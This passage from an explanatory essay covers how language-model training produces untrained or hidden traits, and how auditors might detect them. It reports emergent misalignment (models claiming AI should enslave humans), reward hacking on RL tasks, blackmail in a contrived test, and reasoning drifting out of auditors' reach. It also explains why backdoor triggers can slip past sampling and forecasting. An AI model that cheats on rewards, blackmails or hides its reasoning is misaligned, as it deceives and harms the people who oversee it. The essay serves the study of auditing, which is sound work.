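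The reward can also leave a model's written reasoning free to change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines why models sometimes begin to reason in odd or apparently meaningless language. Koller proves that when an automatic checker supplies the reward, as it does for programs, this training permits unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. In experiments, the drift appeared when the model was learning to solve problems that the original model could not. Reading a model's reasoning is an auditor's simplest tool, but these results show that training can make that reasoning harder to follow while making the model more successful. They do not predict how strange the language will become in a given run.

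### From narrow training to a broad change

A trait can also spread to situations that have little to do with the training data. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

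Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports it in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, that learned to cheat on their tasks. The most serious examples came from models whose prompts described the possible hacks, but some models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents were misaligned more often. Two runs that reward the same cheating can therefore differ in how much misalignment they produce beyond the cheating itself.

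According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training texts, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Secretly inserting security flaws fits a malicious character, so training on such examples makes that whole character more likely. Inserting the same flaws for a class fits a helpful character. This account explains both why the change was broad and the result with the class, but it is loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact.

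Measurements inside models suggest that the mechanism can be simple. Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted the direction in a model's activations that separated its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Removing that direction also reduced emergent misalignment in versions of the model fine-tuned on different data. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Tools could find this untargeted trait probably because fine-tuning here too reused something the model already had. In both cases, though, the researchers knew about the misalignment before they looked for its cause.

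### Traits that the data do not show

Clarke and colleagues' models answered in German because of a hidden transfer of traits that researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by telling a teacher model that it loved owls and asking it for lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists, then used them to train a student model, which was a copy of the original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Traits usually did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

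A short calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose training has then moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, let g be the slope of the model's output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's weights in proportion to (g · d) × g. The overlap between that move and d is proportional to (g · d)², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, including one about numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, but never away.

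For example, let d be (2, 1), where the second weight affects how much the model likes owls, and let g be (1, 1) for a list of numbers. The outputs differ by 3, and a step of size 0.1 moves the student by (0.3, 0.3). This brings the student closer to the teacher's liking for owls, even though it trained only on numbers. But the guarantee applies only to the overall movement. If g were (1, −1), the student would move by (0.1, −0.1), closer to the teacher overall but further from its liking for owls.

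Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe a similar difficulty in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers. Removing examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait from the trained model. The traits they studied were confusion about the current date, blackmail in a highly contrived test, and negative emotion. The first two came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but removing the prompts from the data did not. Other examples in the data must therefore have taught the trait too, and the new answers probably taught the model something that counteracted it.

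Subliminal learning is one of seven possible causes that Engels and Nanda discuss, and they could not identify which examples or properties of the data transmitted the traits. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find learned behaviours by reading a model's training data, because a trait can be consistent enough to pass from one model to another even when no single training example displays it.

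### Finding a trait before training begins

A model's activations may expose traits that a reader of the training data would miss. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels examined the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B. They took the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers and measured how far it pointed in the direction of a given value. This let them predict, without any training, which of the model's values would rise or fall most. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method resembles estimating the selection term of the Price equation in advance, because it estimates which traits tend to accompany the preferred answers.

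Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports that Goodfire similarly used the model's open data and training tools to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test corrections. Only a developer with access to a commercial model's data and intermediate versions could do the same for that model.

Traits that correlate with reward across many episodes are thus good candidates for discovery, even when they don't contribute to the reward. An auditor doesn't always have to name these traits first. Soubki and colleagues chose their dictionary entries by ranking candidates by their correlation with reward, and an auditor could read through such a ranking to look for worrying traits. The ranking would miss traits that are too rare for a reliable estimate or that have no dictionary entry, and it reflects only the correlations at the start of training.

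An auditor could not have predicted from anything measured before training which of Zhong's 60 personas a run would produce. The auditor has to examine the trained model, preferably by comparing it with the version before reinforcement learning. The audits of planted quirks suggest that success would depend on how the trait had entered the weights. Repeating the training would help to show whether a trait follows from the data and the starting model, because such a trait should appear in most runs. Repetition was cheap for a model with 2 billion parameters, but a developer of a frontier model can seldom afford to repeat its main training run.

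## Rare and untrained behaviour in released models

A developer who can't afford to repeat a training run can still learn from what people notice when they use the finished model. Released models have behaved in ways that nobody deliberately trained into them, sometimes on inputs that training barely covered.

### Tokens that training left out

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped the embeddings of GPT models to see whether related words lie close together. They kept finding the same odd strings near the centre of the set, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two, it answered "distribute" and "182". A GPT-3 model's replies to another string, " guiActiveUn", included "You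 are a banana." Given other strings, the model claimed not to have heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

They then tried all 50,257 tokens on the GPT-3 model and rechecked the failures with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these only caused confusion; for example, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics". The other 133 or so were strange, and people now call them glitch tokens.

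Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one number at a time. The developers probably built the vocabulary from text in which these usernames were very common, then removed the forum's posts from the model's training text. The usernames kept their tokens but hardly ever appeared in training.

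Training still affects a token that never appears. Many models have one embedding for reading a token and another for writing it. The model multiplies the writing embedding, u, by its final activations, h, to get the token's score as the next word. At each step, training makes this change:

change in u = step size × (y − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a missing token y is always 0, so every step pushes u away from h. The u vectors of all the missing tokens drift in much the same direction, and the model learns never to write those tokens. The loss changes a token's reading embedding only when the token appears in the input, so it never changes the reading embeddings of missing tokens in this way. Training therefore did not teach the models what to say in place of these tokens.

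### Finding the gap in the weights

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used both effects to find glitch tokens automatically. They measured how closely the direction of each token's writing embedding matched those of tokens known to be unused. They also measured the length of its reading embedding, since weight decay shrinks embeddings that the loss never restores. If each step removes 0.001% of the length, less than 1% is left after 500,000 steps. To confirm a candidate, they gave the model prompts meant to make it repeat the token and checked that the token's probability stayed below 1%.

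In the open model OLMo v1.7, the weight-based measures for finding glitch tokens tracked how often each token had appeared in the training data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Tests of nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 glitch tokens, and 175 of them were among the 2% that the measures ranked as most suspicious.

"Fishing for Magikarp" reports under-trained tokens in every model it tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data, had only 10 confirmed cases, while Gemma 2B had 3,161. A single document can be enough to create such a token. In StarCoder2, some came from one file that listed solutions to a word game. The paper detects these tokens from their embeddings, and this method depends on how developers apply weight decay. An early version of OLMo applied none to its embeddings, so only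 the output embeddings were useful.

Behaviour can thus come from a lack of training pressure. A simple tool can still find the affected tokens, because the lack of training leaves a similar trace in each of them. If a token has a very short embedding, the model will probably mishandle it, but we can't predict from the embedding whether the reply will be "distribute" or an insult.

The replies were partly consistent too. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes correlations between the odd replies of GPT-3 base models and those of the versions trained to follow instructions, strong enough to match several of these versions to their base models. A response that no episode trained can therefore survive further training, perhaps because it depends on weights that the later training barely changed. Yet Rumbelow and Watkins saw replies to identical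 requests vary, even at a setting that should always give the same answer.

Newer models still have glitch tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports one in GPT-5, found through the embeddings of GPT-oss, an open model with the same vocabulary. Asked to repeat the token, the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two words are related in meaning, so GPT-5 may have learned roughly what the Abkhaz word means without learning to write it. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

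Too much exposure to certain words in training can also leave traces in a model's weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words behind some of the strongest patterns in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The paper attributes this to the words being common in the training data and often occurring together.

### Structure left over from early training

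A model may also keep structures that training once favoured but that it no longer needs. Naomi Saphra warned of this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) and compared such structures to the human tailbone. For example, a language model may keep parts that it used early in training to predict from short runs of words. A researcher who examines only the finished model could mistake these parts for essential ones.

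*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurons in classifiers that respond to only one class, which made them look ideal for interpretability. Later research found that these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were left over from early training. They were regular and easy to find, but explained little about how the finished network achieved its results.

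A structure that stops helping disappears only if something removes it, as weight decay removed most of the memorised answers in the small networks that learned modular addition. Researchers can switch a structure off to check whether the model still relies on it, but Saphra points out that this puts the model into unfamiliar states, where it may behave erratically for other reasons. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on versions saved during training. Outsiders can do this only when developers publish those versions, as Pythia's did. Biderman and colleagues cite one such study, which found that the general mechanisms stayed the same over training while the neurons involved changed considerably.

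### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Glitch tokens came from a lack of training, but strange behaviour can also come from training when a laboratory doesn't notice what it has rewarded. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began to check for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. The company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. This didn't seem alarming, and the company resumed its investigation only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

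In the second analysis, OpenAI found that 66.7% of goblin mentions were in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, although these made up only 2.5% of responses. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 80 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with those words.

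That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it, and that developers may have strengthened it by reusing model outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

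This habit fits the optimistic argument in most respects. Reward strengthened it over many episodes, it was consistent, and anyone who counted the right word could find it. But it reached several released models before OpenAI understood it. OpenAI explained it by comparing outputs, rewards and training data, and the company's account mentions no tool that reads activations. Such a tool did help explain the Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but in both cases someone had noticed the behaviour first.

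### What users and tests can miss

A goblin in a response is easy to remember, and a frequent user may see several. But if a model writes a billion responses a day and gives a slightly wrong medicine dose in one in a million, it makes 1,000 such errors a day, possibly to 1,000 different people. Each person who notices the error is likely to take it for an ordinary mistake. Users are therefore more likely to report behaviour that is frequent, funny or obviously odd, and nobody has counted how often other rare behaviour occurs.

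Developers can test a model before release, but they need very large samples to find rare behaviour. If a behaviour has probability p per response, the chance of missing it in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence:

n ≈ 3/p

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, a tester needs about 3 million responses, and a person or program has to recognise the behaviour among them. By the same calculation, a test of 1,000 responses that finds no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

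Researchers who study a model's internals on sample texts face the same problem. Tigges and colleagues used a collection of 10 billion tokens for comparison in their neuron study. A trigger that occurs once per trillion tokens has an expected count of 0.01 in a corpus of that size, so it has about a 99% chance of being absent, though a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain it about 15 times. Even a trigger planted once in each of 250 documents in that training set would have about an 85% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10 billion tokens.

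### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each test query and use the largest values to forecast what will happen with many more queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n:

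−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in queries. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have about a 1.7% chance.

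The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were also fairly accurate.

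Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

These are good results for a method that needs no example of the failure. But Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase. The method also needs the risk to rise fairly smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A backdoor could break that pattern. Every query without the trigger might have a risk close to zero, with no trend that would predict the jump when the trigger appears.

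### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice on random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Spanish tokens. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

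One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more common the search made them. Suppose researchers make the relevant inputs 10,000 times more common, and the model then produces the token in 1% of runs. Counting each of those runs as 1/10,000 gives an estimate of one in a million.

The other approach extrapolates from activations and does not need to find any input that produces the target token. The best version splits each final activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the target token scores highest only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 samples, the estimate is one in a million even if no real sample had both. The estimate is correct only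 if the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is infeasible to find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but treating its outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

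The ranking also depended on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no successful input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, which the original score could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that accepts zeros and tested a new method that moves through activation space in stages. If one activation in ten reaches each stage from the one before, six stages give an estimate of one in a million.

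When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied with the older activation method on the third. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because its errors tended to be overestimates. That bias might suit a developer worried about catastrophe, but not one with little time to investigate false alarms.

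These experiments used tiny networks and random tokens as inputs, and each behaviour was a single word, so they are far from a test of a released model. Wu and Hilton suggest that a broad enough range of inputs could one day help to detect a model that behaves well only in training, because it would include, with at least a small probability, any situation the model might meet after release. Even then, someone would have to define the bad behaviour before estimating its probability, so the method could not reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought of.
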